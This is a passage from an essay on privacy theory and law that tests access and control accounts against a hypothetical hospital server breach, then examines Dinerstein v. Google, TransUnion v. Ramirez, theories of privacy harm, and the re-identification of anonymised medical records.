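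Kevin Macnish, who writes on the ethics of surveillance, gives another well-known case. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him, truthfully, that she hasn't opened it, and he is very relieved. He thinks he lost control of the diary for half an hour but did not lose any privacy.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agree that the stranger did nothing wrong, but they say this is because Macnish left the diary there himself. They compare it to a diary that the wind blows out of a bag, where a helpful passer-by cannot avoid reading a few lines while picking it up. As with the patient's windblown test results, nobody has violated a right, even though someone has read the information, because no other person is responsible for the loss of control. Macnish's diary is therefore a poor guide to the server case, where the technician,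 not the patients, left the files exposed. The diary would be a closer comparison if lightning had knocked out the password protection.

The relief Macnish describes is still some evidence. Most patients would be relieved to hear that nobody had opened their file, which suggests that what they feared most had not happened. But they may still have a complaint, just as passengers who are relieved that a drunk pilot landed safely can have one against him.

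### Telling everyone, and Lundgren's dilemma

Parent also thought that control accounts miss some real losses of privacy. Suppose a man freely tells a friend everything about himself, however intimate. He is in control the whole time, so a control theorist seems bound to say that he keeps all his privacy, which Parent found implausible. The same problem arises if a patient posts her entire medical record on a public website.

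A control theorist can reply that she had control when she posted the record but has much less now, since she cannot choose who reads the record. On this reply, people have privacy to the degree that they have control. But then all 100,000 patients lost some privacy when the technician forgot the password, and Thomson's neighbour took some of your privacy by inventing his device.

In *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, the philosopher Lundgren (2021) refers to a dilemma he had posed a year earlier by combining these objections. He suggested that a control theorist might deal with the diary by saying that people keep their privacy as long as others respect that they *should* have control, as the stranger in the coffee shop did. But then nobody can lose privacy by revealing things to respectful people. In his example, a couple accidentally leaves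 a webcam streaming, and strangers see intimate details of their relationship. Even if every viewer respects that the couple should have control, it is hard to believe that the couple has lost no privacy.

The result in the server case is the same if we replace the intruder with a conscientious engineer who reads 500 files only to find out which hospital to warn. He respects the patients' say throughout, but he now knows about their miscarriages and addictions. So the reply that handles the oversharing patient brings back the problem of the unused X-ray device, and the reply that handles the diary brings back the problem of disclosure. Lundgren concluded that privacy cannot be defined as control. He also considered defining it as control over how we present ourselves to others, which we keep if our diary stays closed. But we lose some of this control only when someone learns something, so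 he thought the definition was really about access.

Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, denied that people lose any privacy when they reveal things with full control. When he tells a friend that he is going to become a parent and has certain health problems, he includes the friend in his private life. His harder example is the philosopher Peter Railton, who spoke openly about his depression in a 2015 lecture and allowed others to put the text online. Menges thought it was at least sensible to say that Railton shared private information with his profession without losing privacy. Someone who reveals things under a truth drug does lose privacy, because the drug takes away their control. Many people who publish their lives online without understanding how the website works probably lose privacy too.

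In *Three Control Views on Privacy*, Menges added that disclosure often threatens *future* privacy, because the people who hear a secret can pass it on. This explains why oversharing seems risky. But suppose the patient fully understood the website, and a million people have now read, as she wished, that she has depression. On Menges's view, she has as much privacy about her depression as she had when nobody knew. It seems simpler to say that she has less privacy and that nobody has wronged her. Parent's objection is therefore quite strong against control as a definition of privacy but weak against control as an account of the *right* to privacy, since a person who freely publishes her record has no complaint on either view.

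### Control as choice

We have so far taken the meaning of "control" for granted. Most control theorists have used it to mean a choice about what happens. Charles Fried wrote that a person with privacy "is able to grant or deny access to others", and Froomkin's definition is similar. Lawyers still defend the idea. Birnhack (2024), in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*, does so while conceding that in practice people have little control, especially against companies whose business depends on data.

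By Fried's wording, all 100,000 patients lost privacy as soon as the technician put their files on the open server, because none of them could deny access to a stranger who found it. A critic could object that the patients could never have stopped a curious hospital employee from looking either. Fried's defender has to say that every patient accepts that lack of control over staff, and that the missing password caused a further loss.

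Julie Inness proposed a narrower version in 1992, on which people keep control as long as they can probably regulate the outcome without emergency manoeuvres, such as hiding under the bed from a Peeping Tom. Menges found this somewhat ad hoc and rebuilt it around autonomy. Kidnappers who lock you in a room with a window onto the street have left you a way out, but they have diminished your control by leaving you only bad options. He suggested that others similarly diminish your privacy when they restrict your options about your data in a way that diminishes your autonomy. Parent's neighbour does not do this while he refuses to use the device, because it is still up to you whether he learns what happens in your house.

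For the 80,000 untouched files, this version probably gives the same answer, as long as strangers were unlikely to open them. The 19,500 unread copies are harder to judge. Whether the intruder reads them depends on his mood, and the patients can do nothing about it. That looks like a loss of choice, which would bring the total to 20,000. But Parent's neighbour could also change his mind and look. A defender might say that the neighbour has decided not to look while the intruder just lost interest, though it would be odd if a patient's privacy depended on that difference.

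Menges thinks control as choice fails for a different reason. Suppose you email your friends abroad to say you have fallen in love, but your housemate has secretly hacked the email service so that every message arrives scrambled. He has taken away your choice to tell your friends but none of your privacy, since nobody has learned anything.

Hospitals face a version of this. Suppose the intruder encrypts all 100,000 files and demands a ransom for the key. A patient now cannot show her record to a new cardiologist. She has lost an important choice about her health data and may be in danger, but if anything her record is more private than before. Someone could reply that privacy is only about the choice to *conceal*. Menges (2024) answered in *The right to privacy and the deep self* that the housemate interferes with this choice as well, because he now decides whether the information stays concealed.

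### Negative control and the tapped phone

In their theory of the right to privacy, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguished three kinds of control over information, modelled on three ideas of freedom in political philosophy. People have *positive control* over information if they can successfully give someone access to it, *republican control* if nobody else is able to get it, and *negative control* if they can stop someone who tries to get it.

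The right to privacy cannot be a right to positive control. In Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's example, Smith likes to tell a colleague, Jones, about his sex life, and one day Jones puts his fingers in his ears. Jones has thwarted Smith, but it would be absurd to say that he violated Smith's right to privacy. You lose republican control when Thomson's neighbour invents his device. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agreed with Thomson that this violates no right, so they chose negative control. On their view, A violates B's right to privacy when B involuntarily loses negative control over personal information through actions for which A is responsible.

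In Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's test case, Smith taps the telephone of his neighbour Jones, who is on holiday for several months and never uses it. Smith hears nothing, yet they thought that he clearly violates Jones's right to privacy. The access account cannot explain this. On their account, Jones loses negative control because Smith attempts to listen and Jones cannot stop him.

They applied the same reasoning to intelligence agencies. Once an agency has stored people's information in its database, they wrote, it has undermined their ability to control access, even if no employee ever looks. The intruder's laptop is similar, so he violated the rights of 20,000 patients, but not those of the other 80,000, whose files nobody attempted to get. This result depends heavily on what the intruder was trying to do. If he had set out to copy the whole server and his connection had failed after 20,000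 files, he would have attempted to get all 100,000. He would then have violated the rights of five times as many patients, although what happened to each file would be the same in both cases.

Read literally, the definition also implies that all 100,000 patients lost negative control, so Thomson's objection applies again. Menges noted that a capability can disappear without anyone testing it. A woman whose drink someone has spiked with knockout drops cannot prevent others from touching her, whether or not anyone tries. Similarly, the patients could not have prevented anyone from opening their files during those three weeks.

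Lauritz Munch and Lundgren separately attacked the account from the other side, arguing that Smith can violate Jones's right even if Jones keeps negative control. In Munch's case, Jones has a gadget that detects the wiretap and can shut it off at the push of a button, but he does not push it and Smith goes ahead. Smith still violates Jones's right, just as an attacker violates the rights of a victim who could have fought back. In Lundgren's case, Jones has a machine that blocks the tap. If Smith's tap violates Jones's right when it fails by malfunction, as Mainz and Uhrenfeldt had said, it is hard to see why it would not when Jones's machine makes it fail.

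Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, accepted that these were real counterexamples and suggested a new definition, on which a person has negative control if nobody tries to get the information, or if someone tries and fails because of the person's own efforts to prevent it, chance or the other party's incompetence. In Munch's case, Smith does not fail, so Jones loses control and Smith violates his right. In Lundgren's, Smith fails because of Jones's machine, so he has only made a wrongful attempt.

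This definition suits a telephone better than a medical record, because patients do not guard their own files. If the hospital's security team blocks an intruder, his attempt fails for none of the listed reasons, so the definition, taken literally, implies that the patients lose negative control even though he got nothing. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt offered the definition only as a starting point, and they could extend it to include the efforts of people who guard information on someone's behalf. But a patient's "control" would then consist mostly of other people's efforts.

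They also changed their minds about the original wiretap. In a footnote, they wrote that nobody violates the right to privacy unless someone actually loses privacy, and in the same article they agreed that privacy itself should not be defined as control. They now hold that Smith wrongs Jones by trying and failing to violate his right. On this later view, the intruder violated the rights of only 500 patients, but he may still have wronged the other 19,500 if he copied their files as a step towards reading them.

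### Source control

Menges developed a third kind of control, borrowed from debates about free will. He begins with John Locke's example of a man who happily stays in a room to talk to someone he likes, unaware that the door is locked. The man could not have left, but staying is still his own doing because it comes from what he wants. Menges calls this *source control*. It requires only that what happens comes from the person in the right way, not that the person can choose between options.

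On this view, people have privacy about a piece of information as long as, if it flows, they are the right kind of source of the flow. A patient has privacy about her depression if anyone who learns of it does so because she let them. Menges leaves open exactly what makes someone the right kind of source, but suggests, as an illustration, that the patient might have to want the information to flow and also want to have that desire.

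This account handles the cases that are problems for the others. No information flows to the neighbour while the X-ray device is off, or to anyone when the housemate scrambles the emails or the intruder scrambles the files. When Railton lectures on his depression, information does flow, but he is its source.

Whether the patients in the server case lost privacy depends on what counts as a flow of data. In a footnote to *Three Control Views on Privacy*, Menges says that data flow as soon as they move away from their source, like a trickle of water, even if nobody receives them. On that reading, the 20,000 copied files flowed to the laptop, and 20,000 patients lost privacy. One could even say that all 100,000 files flowed when the technician moved them to the open server. But hospitals make backups, and it would be strange if every backup reduced patients' privacy. Menges could reply that patients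 are the right kind of source of such ordinary transfers, because they accepted them when they sought treatment.

Menges, by contrast, says in *A Defense of Privacy as Control* that the information in the forgotten diary has not flowed because nobody has learned it. On that view, only 500 patients lost privacy.

Menges takes the same line in his later paper on the right to privacy. He describes an unread email as information that has not flowed, and says that strangers who read it move it from not being known to being known. (He takes the metaphor of flow from Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of contextual integrity judges flows by the norms of the setting.) He holds that others owe it to us not to make personal information about us flow unless the flow expresses, and does not conflict with, our "deep self", meaning the stable desires that we have for their own sake. He no longer requires us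 to want to have these desires, because small children have few such reflective wants. If his three-year-old daughter has chickenpox and loves it when her grandfather looks after her, he does not infringe her right by telling her grandfather that she is ill. On this account, the intruder infringed the rights of 500 patients, while a person who has an X-ray device but does not use it infringes nobody's.

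### A right not to be put at risk

None of the accounts on which only 500 patients lost privacy gives the others a privacy complaint against the technician. Lundgren suggested how an access theorist could supply one. He kept the view that people lose privacy only when someone gets their information, but proposed that someone could also infringe their *right* to privacy by putting that information at substantial risk of access.

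Lundgren builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of a general right not to have others expose us to risk. Suppose Jane does something that she knows is more than 99% likely to expose a very private matter of Joe's. If exposing it would infringe his right, Lundgren thinks she infringes it even if they are lucky and nothing comes out. His next example is close to the case of the medical server. A hacker breaks the protection on a secure online store where you keep very personal information, so that anyone can read it, but nobody does. Lundgren thinks it reasonable to say that the hacker infringed your right to privacy. If the hacker infringed only some other right, it would be hard to explain why exposing private information differs from exposing information that isn't sensitive.

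Munch has defended similar ideas about privacy and risk. He draws the same kind of distinction in the title of a 2024 article, which says that the American agency did not diminish people's privacy but might have violated their right to it.

On this view, the technician infringed the rights of all 100,000 patients by putting their files at risk, although only 500 of them lost any privacy. The table compares the accounts. Where a theorist wrote only about privacy, and not about a right to it, the count of infringed rights assumes that people have a right to privacy as that theorist defines it.

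| Account | Patients who lost privacy | Patients whose right someone infringed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 500 | 500 |
| Choice, on Fried's wording | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Choice, on the rebuilt version of Inness's view | 20,000, or 500 if boredom counts as refusing to look | the same |
| Negative control, 2020 | not defined | 20,000, or 100,000 on a literal reading |
| Negative control, 2021 | 500 | 500 |
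| Source control, no receiver needed | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Source control, receiver needed | 500 | 500 |
| Access, plus a right against risk | 500 | 100,000, if the risk was substantial |

The condition in the last row is important. In the example, the intruder read one file in 200 and copied one in five. If we take those proportions as a rough guide to the risk, each patient faced a 0.5% chance that a stranger would read their file, far below Jane's 99%. Lundgren gives no threshold, though he mentions that one could require a substantial increase in risk. That risk might well seem substantial for a record of an abortion or a psychosis, but perhaps not for a record of a sprained ankle. One could also say that imposing a small risk infringes the right but is easy to justify.

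It is also unclear who imposes a risk. Lundgren asks whether the door maker, the state or the warder puts a prisoner's privacy at risk when a cell door has a hatch. In this case, it could be the technician, the managers who gave him no checklist or the company that sold a server with no default password. Lundgren sets the problem aside because control accounts have it too. That is a fair reply to control theorists, but a patient would still need to know whom to complain to.

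He also considers a hatch that cannot open, though the prisoner doesn't know this and may behave as if someone could look in at any time. If the right to privacy were extended to cover this case, people would infringe it by making someone *believe* that their information is at risk. A hospital that told 100,000 patients about a breach that never happened would then infringe their right to privacy. Lundgren thinks this confuses the right to privacy with a right to know that one's privacy is safe. His aim was only to show that people who share the intuition that exposure alone is a violation need not adopt a control account, and he was not defending the intuition itself.

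Mainz and Uhrenfeldt raised two objections to the right against risk. In the first, your neighbour is about to peep through your bedroom window when you close the curtains. The curtains are old and could easily have fallen down, but they hold. It seems more natural to say that he tried and failed to violate your right than that he violated it. Counting the risk as a violation, they wrote, is like counting attempted murder as murder. Their second objection is that Lundgren's proposal fails his own test. He had insisted that the right to privacy must match the concept of privacy, but on his proposal someone can infringe the right without the other person losing any privacy.

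Lundgren had already compared such cases with murder. He wrote that if we deny that the wiretap on the unused phone violates Jones's right to privacy, we can still say that the attempt is wrong and closely related to that right, just as the right to life protects us morally from attempted murder as well as murder. This is a sensible compromise for wiretappers and peeping neighbours, but the technician was careless and did not attempt anything. He is more like a driver who speeds past a playground and happens to hit nobody, and it is much less obvious that "a failed attempt" describes what that driver did to the children.

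### What the hospital owes the other patients

Suppose the hospital's managers ask whether they owe anything to the 80,000 patients whose files nobody opened. In real life they would probably have to write to everyone, because they could not be sure who had read what. Here they know from the logs, but most people would still think the hospital owed these patients at least an explanation and a properly protected server.

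The control accounts explain this surprisingly badly. If control is choice in Fried's sense, the hospital took something from all 100,000 patients. That is the right result, but the account reaches it too easily, since patients are also unable to deny access at any hospital that lets an administrator open every record. If control is negative control, as Mainz and Uhrenfeldt understood it, the 80,000 have no complaint because nobody tried to get their files. They have none under source control either, because their information never reached anyone.

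An access theorist can say that the complaint is about the hospital breaking its commitment to keep the files safe, not about privacy. A bank that leaves its vault open overnight owes its customers an explanation even if nobody touched their boxes. This is a good account, and it also explains why the hospital owes something to the patients in particular, since it accepted the files from them.

But it covers only people who have made such an undertaking. Suppose the technician had set a password, and a hacker who had never heard of any of the patients removed it for fun and left without opening a file. The hacker promised the patients nothing and learned nothing about them. The server belongs to the hospital, so he did not trespass on the patients' property. If he wronged the patients as well as the hospital, a right against risk seems the most natural explanation.

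That right also explains why the hospital owes more to some patients than to others. For the 80,000, the danger ended when the hospital closed the server. For the 19,500, it continued for as long as the intruder had the laptop, so the hospital had a reason to help the police find it. Hansson's version of the right keeps its demands reasonable by allowing others to expose a person to risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Any electronic record carries some risk, but patients benefit when an emergency doctor can look up their allergies, whereas they gain nothing from a missing password.

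A sceptic can still say that the hospital owed its duty to be careful to the public at large, and so wronged nobody whose file stayed closed. Similarly, the speeding driver did something wrong, but it would be a little strange for each child in the playground to demand an apology. The argument is harder to make about the hospital, because the patients, unlike the children, had entrusted it with their secrets. If the sceptic is mistaken, the server case involves far more harmless wrongs than the phone case, since the hospital wronged 80,000 people who are no worse off. Whether anyone should compensate them is a further question, which European and British courts have faced in cases about data that perhaps nobody read.

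## Hospital records given to Google in Chicago

A Chicago hospital gave Google patient records so that the company could train software on them. A former patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued them both and lost twice, for different reasons. In *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago* (2020), a trial judge in the Northern District of Illinois thought he had plausibly alleged that the hospital broke a promise to him, but not that this had cost him any money. In *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), the Seventh Circuit held that he had no injury that would allow him to sue in federal court. Both courts ruled before any trial, so neither tested his allegations against evidence.

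### What the hospital sent and what it had promised

In December 2016, the University of Chicago and its medical centre agreed to send Google the electronic records of every adult they had treated from January 2010 to June 2016. Google would use the records to train models that predict medical events, such as readmission soon after discharge. The University would get a permanent licence to use the trained models for its own non-commercial research. Ethics boards approved the study without requiring the patients' consent.

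Under the agreement, the University was to remove direct identifiers such as names, phone numbers and street addresses. It left in demographic details, diagnoses, procedures, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs, dates of service and clinicians' free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco, which supplied records for the same study, shared neither the dates nor the notes.

The dates matter under HIPAA, the main American health privacy law. A hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes all eighteen listed identifiers, including any date more exact than a year, or if an expert documents that the risk of re-identification is very small. It can also share a "limited data set", which may keep the dates, for research if the recipient promises not to identify anyone. The Chicago records look like a limited data set, although the partners described them as de-identified.

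Dinerstein had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, carrying a smartphone with Google apps that, he said, reported his location. He argued that Google could identify his record by matching the times his phone was in the hospital with the dates in the records. He did not allege that Google had done this, and the agreement forbade it.

The hospital had given him two documents. He signed one, agreeing that the hospital could use and share his information for approved research of minimal risk, and that he would get no payment if the research turned out to be valuable. In return, the hospital promised that "all efforts" would go into protecting his privacy. In the other, a privacy notice, the hospital promised to get his written permission before selling his medical information.

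Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer, who heard the case in the Northern District of Illinois, thought the promise of "all efforts" was too vague to enforce, since it did not specify any particular effort. The promise about sales was clearer. HIPAA counts a disclosure as a sale if the hospital receives something in exchange, directly or indirectly, even if it is not money. The University argued that a sale normally involves a payment, and Google argued that the two were only exchanging research. Pallmeyer was not persuaded, and found it plausible that the University had sold Dinerstein's information for the licence without the permission it had promised to get.

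He still lost, because Illinois requires anyone suing for breach of contract to show damages, and he could not show that the breach had cost him anything. He had also alleged anxiety and distress, but Illinois allows damages for distress over a broken contract only in narrow circumstances.

### The letter in the desk drawer

Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal courts may decide only "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must have standing. Plaintiffs must show a concrete injury that affects them in particular and has happened or is about to happen. They must also show that the defendant caused it and that a court could remedy it.

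The US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) is the leading case on what makes an injury concrete. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the salesman refused to sell him one because a credit report listed him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same alert in their files. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, but had not sent out the files of the other 6,332.

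The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to sue over the inaccurate files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the others to the subjects of a defamatory letter that its writer left in a desk drawer. He also rejected their argument that TransUnion had put them at risk. He reasoned that a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely cannot claim damages for a crash that did not happen. People who face an imminent and substantial risk may ask a court to prevent the harm, but they cannot collect money for the risk alone.

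Kavanaugh added that many of the 6,332 would first learn of their "injury" when a cheque arrived. Under this ruling, a federal court would not award damages to the 80,000 patients whose files nobody opened on the unprotected server, even though Lundgren's right against risk may be a good account of what the hospital owed them.

Kavanaugh made that remark about people who were only at risk, so it does not rule out every lawsuit over a wrong that the victim never noticed. Elsewhere in the opinion, he listed the disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs) among the intangible harms that count as concrete. A man who reads his neighbour's diary commits the intrusion whether or not she later loses anything. So the Court's "concrete harm" covers some acts that we have been calling harmless wrongs, provided that judges have traditionally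 heard complaints about them.

In a footnote on defamation, the Court said that a company's staff do not usually publish a statement by processing it unless someone reads it. If later courts applied this idea to privacy, it could matter a good deal for AI training, where a program may process millions of records that no employee reads.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent. In an earlier case he had distinguished duties owed to the public from rights that belong to a particular person, such as rights over property or under a contract. He argued that, historically, someone whose own right had been violated could sue without showing any further damage. This is close to the distinction between doing wrong in general and wronging somebody. Justice Elena Kagan joined him but wrote separately. Howe (2021) reported in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that she still thought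 the Constitution requires a concrete injury, but expected her view to lead to the same result as his in nearly every case.

### Dinerstein's injuries

Pallmeyer ruled before *TransUnion* and found that Dinerstein had standing to sue. She compared the invasion of his privacy to trespass on land, where the absence of damage is no defence, as in Ripstein's example of the napping stranger. The Seventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, heard the case after *TransUnion* and held that none of the injuries he claimed gave him standing.

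He claimed first that sending the records to Google was itself an invasion of his privacy, even if Google never identified him. He had dropped an earlier claim of intrusion and relied instead on breach of medical confidentiality, which people can sue over in some states but not in Illinois. The judges thought the closest traditional parallel was publicising someone's private life. But he could not cite a case that anyone had won over anonymous information, and the judges doubted that releasing it could injure anyone.

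Dinerstein replied that the records were not anonymous enough. He cited a 2017 talk in which one of the University's informatics officers said that the usual process for anonymizing records can leave clues in clinical notes, such as a patient's age, home town or family relations. The court answered that the talk described typical practice, not what Chicago had done, and that Dinerstein had not named any detail, apart from the dates, that should have been removed but was not. This requirement was hard to meet, because a patient cannot know what was left in without seeing what the hospital sent, and he needs standing before he can make the hospital show him. The judges could fairly reply that without this requirement, anyone with a suspicion could force a hospital to open its files.

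His second claim concerned the risk that Google would identify him later. After *TransUnion* he could not get damages for this risk, and he could not get an order against Google because the danger was not imminent. The court contrasted his case with that of shoppers whose card numbers hackers had stolen. People steal card numbers to use them, but Google had promised not to identify anyone, and Dinerstein did not allege that it had tried or meant to.

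This reasoning is somewhat awkward, because the court treated Google's contract with the University as good evidence that Dinerstein was safe, but held that the University's breach of its contract with him would not count as an injury. He was not a party to the agreement with Google, so he might have had trouble enforcing it if Google broke it. Still, the court was probably right that nothing suggested Google had tried to identify him, and that would have been enough to support its conclusion.

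Dinerstein also argued that he had overpaid for his treatment, because the price included confidentiality that he did not get. The court found this implausible, since the hospital charged no separate fee for confidentiality and he had agreed that it could share his data for research. The court also declined to extend the overpayment argument beyond cases about defective products, where it is usually made.

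He also argued that the University had profited from his data and owed him a share, perhaps as a royalty. The court rejected this for three reasons. Illinois law gives patients no property right in their records, which belong to the provider. He had signed away any claim to compensation. And an injury has to be a loss to the plaintiff, so the defendant's gain was not enough. He could not show that his records were worth less to him after Google had a copy.

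The last answer seems right as far as it goes, and it shows how poorly the language of property fits his complaint. If someone copies your diary and sells the copy, you still have the diary, and your complaint isn't about its resale value.

Dinerstein's last claim was that breaking a contract is an injury by itself. History supported him, because common-law courts used to award a token sum, called nominal damages, to people who lost nothing by a breach. The Seventh Circuit accepted this history but held that it was no longer enough after *TransUnion*, where the Supreme Court said that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". It therefore concluded that Dinerstein could not sue in federal court over a broken promise that had no further effect. It acknowledged that the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had decided the other way a year earlier.

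### What the court left open

The Seventh Circuit changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the University had sold the records or broken its promise. The judges described the transfer as causing Dinerstein no harm, but they did not say that it was lawful or right.

The best argument that he was wronged is that the hospital made him a promise and, if Pallmeyer read the notice correctly, broke it. Breaking a promise is probably the most familiar way to wrong someone without harming them. Suppose you lend a friend a book on condition that he does not lend it to his brother. He lends it anyway, and the brother returns it the next day, unread and undamaged. Your friend has not harmed you, but he still owes you an apology.

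The University could reply that Dinerstein knew it shared data for research and that some of the research might make money. Few patients would think of a licence to use prediction software as payment for their data. This reply is serious because a promise binds people to what both sides could reasonably have understood by it, which need not match the definition in a federal regulation. But the patients could not have known that the hospital was getting anything in return.

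If sharing records wrongs patients only by breaking a promise to them, a hospital could avoid wronging anybody by writing a vaguer notice. Anyone who thinks patients would still have a complaint needs to show that the hospital owed them a say regardless of what the notice said.

### How much should count as a privacy harm

American legal scholars disagree about whether the law should respond to cases like this by recognising more kinds of harm. In his 2011 essay, Calo argued for a narrow account of privacy harm, which he thought would help courts and regulators recognise real cases and choose the right remedies. He divided privacy harms into two groups. *Subjective* harms are unpleasant states of mind, such as anxiety or embarrassment, that come from believing that someone is observing you against your wishes. *Objective* harms, such as identity theft, occur when someone uses information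 about you against you in a way that you did not expect or could not refuse.

He compared the two to assault and battery. In law, battery is unwanted contact and assault is the fear of it, and either can happen without the other. On his account, a person can suffer a subjective harm when nobody is watching, as when she wrongly believes there is a camera in her bedroom. And a computer can cause an objective harm without any human seeing the data, for example by using it to keep her off a flight.

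Calo held that a risk of harm is not itself a harm, just as the chance of a burn is not a burn. He also accepted that people can violate someone's privacy without harming her. He gave the example of an employee who looks at a record, forms no judgment, and is never found out. This is almost exactly the case of the analyst and the woman with depression. He suggested that we see a harm there because we know about the intrusion and imagine how the person whose record it was would feel if she knew.

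He supported this with a thought experiment. An inventor builds a telescope that lets her watch the private lives of creatures on a distant planet, though she can never affect them. Calo's intuition was that this is nothing to worry about, although she sees as much as a voyeur would. But people may be unconcerned because they feel no tie to the creatures. If the inventor had been their doctor and had promised not to look, the case would seem much less innocent. Calo can accept this, because he was denying that there is a harm, not that there is a violation.

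On Calo's account, the Chicago patients who never heard that Google had their records suffered no harm. Dinerstein did hear, and if he was anxious that someone at Google might be looking at his records, he suffered a subjective harm. It is hard to believe that he had a complaint only because he read the news, so it matters that Calo allows for privacy violations without harm.

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the American law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove instead wanted courts to recognise many more kinds of harm. A review on the website Jotwell listed the fourteen types in an early draft, which included physical and economic harms, but also "thwarted expectation", "vulnerability" and "control" harms. Solove later wrote that readers had found so many overlapping categories unwieldy, and that he and Citron had regrouped them under seven headings.

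On this approach, Dinerstein could say that the University harmed him by thwarting his expectations and taking away his control. This is useful in practice if judges will listen only to people who have suffered harm, because people with a good complaint then need a harm to name. Citron and Solove also thought that courts overlook injuries that are small for each person but large in total because many companies inflict them on many people.

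The disadvantage, as with the woman with depression, is that a "control harm" is hard to tell apart from the wrong itself. Seventh Circuit judges would probably say that Dinerstein had relabelled an injury in law as an injury in fact.

Citron and Solove made a second proposal that avoids this problem. They argued that courts often should not require harm, because it is irrelevant to the purpose of the lawsuit. It makes sense to ask what someone lost if the aim is to compensate her, but not if the aim is to deter companies from breaking the rules, just as a police officer can fine someone for speeding without finding an injured pedestrian. This proposal is better for anyone who believes in harmless wrongs, because they do not have to pretend that those wrongs are harmful. But it faces a constitutional difficulty, because the majority in *TransUnion* thought that general enforcement of the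 law was a job for the executive branch, which answers to voters, and not for private citizens and their lawyers.

Neither side relies much on what people report. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) criticised the standard lists of privacy harms for growing out of American case law, when research suggests that people experience these harms quite differently. That may be a reason to widen the lists, but it does not help with patients who experience nothing because they never find out what happened to their data.

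### Is a record without a name still about you?

Froomkin's definition concerns control over information "about oneself". The University released the Chicago records, so the definition applies if they were still information about Dinerstein after his name was removed. In practice, that depends first on how easily someone could link the records back to him.

The best-known demonstration that patients can be identified from records without names comes from Massachusetts. In the 1990s, a state agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees with the names and addresses removed, and Governor William Weld assured the public that this protected the patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge, and she bought the city's voter list for twenty dollars. Six people on it shared his date of birth. Three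 of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. She used his date of birth, sex and ZIP code to pick out his hospital record.

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, later argued that the case was less alarming than it sounded. Many adults in Cambridge were not on the voter list, so the match alone could not prove that the record was Weld's. Sweeney could be confident because Weld had collapsed in public and newspapers had reported his hospital stay. Officials have since added full dates of birth and small postal districts to the HIPAA list of identifiers.

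Dinerstein's complaint cited two later studies, which the Northern District of Illinois noted in its ruling. In the earlier one, Sweeney compared newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital with records from Washington State, and re-identified 43 per cent of the people in the stories. Details such as the date and type of accident can therefore help identify a patient. In the other study, researchers re-identified 95 per cent of the adults in a data set from movement patterns recorded by activity trackers, but they already had other tracker data on the same people. A burglar with a stolen laptop would not have such data, but a company that records where people's phones are might have something similar.

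Software that removes names from free-text notes may still leave clues that only a well-informed reader would notice. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could often infer where people lived from their ordinary online posts. One person complained about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers in Melbourne know well. A model could make inferences just as easily from a clinical note that mentions a patient's job at the only zoo in town.

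The same record can be anonymous to one reader and identifiable to another, so Dinerstein was right to ask what Google could do with his record, and not just whether his name was on it. This does not show that Google identified anyone, but it does mean that whether a record is de-identified depends on its likely readers as well as its contents.

An English case raised almost directly the question of whether using health records can wrong patients if nobody could ever link the records to them. Source Informatics, an American-owned company, wanted to know which drugs individual family doctors prescribed, so that drug companies could target their marketing better. According to SCL's *Processing Anonymous Data*, pharmacists typed prescriptions into their databases as usual, and the company gave them software that downloaded only the details that did not identify patients. It paid the pharmacists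 a fee for this data.

The Department of Health advised that this would be a breach of confidence, and in May 1999 the High Court agreed. The Independent reported Mr Justice Latham's view that confidential information remained confidential after being made anonymous. According to CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, he held that patients had implicitly agreed to the use of their data for treatment and related purposes, but not to its sale to drug companies. His reasoning is close to the repaired version of Froomkin's definition, which includes control over the terms of release.

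The Court of Appeal reversed the decision that December. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), it held that the law of confidence exists to protect personal privacy, and that a patient has "no right to control" how others use the information on a prescription as long as her privacy is not at risk. The judges called the Department's arguments "not merely unconvincing but wholly unreal", according to Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence*. The legal scholars Beyleveld and Histed criticised the ruling in *Betrayal of Confidence in the Court of Appeal* (2000). The government accepted it. Asked in Parliament about companies exploiting anonymous genetic data, a health minister replied that effectively anonymised data were no longer confidential, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 April 2000 vol 348 c462W* (2000). But genetic data are an unusually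 hard case for this view, because a long enough stretch of someone's genome can identify him without a name.

The Court of Appeal's view is persuasive if privacy is understood narrowly. If a drug company learns that a doctor wrote forty prescriptions for an antidepressant in March, it learns nothing new about any individual patient, so on the access account nobody has lost any privacy.

But a patient may care about how her information is used as well as who knows it. Suppose a woman who thinks contraception is a sin once took the pill for a medical reason, and the company uses her prescription data to help sell the pill to others. Nobody will ever connect her with the data, yet she might reasonably say that she gave her doctor the information for one purpose and would have refused the other. Or suppose a woman recognises her own miscarriage in a textbook, even though her name and other details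 have been removed and no other reader could know it was hers.

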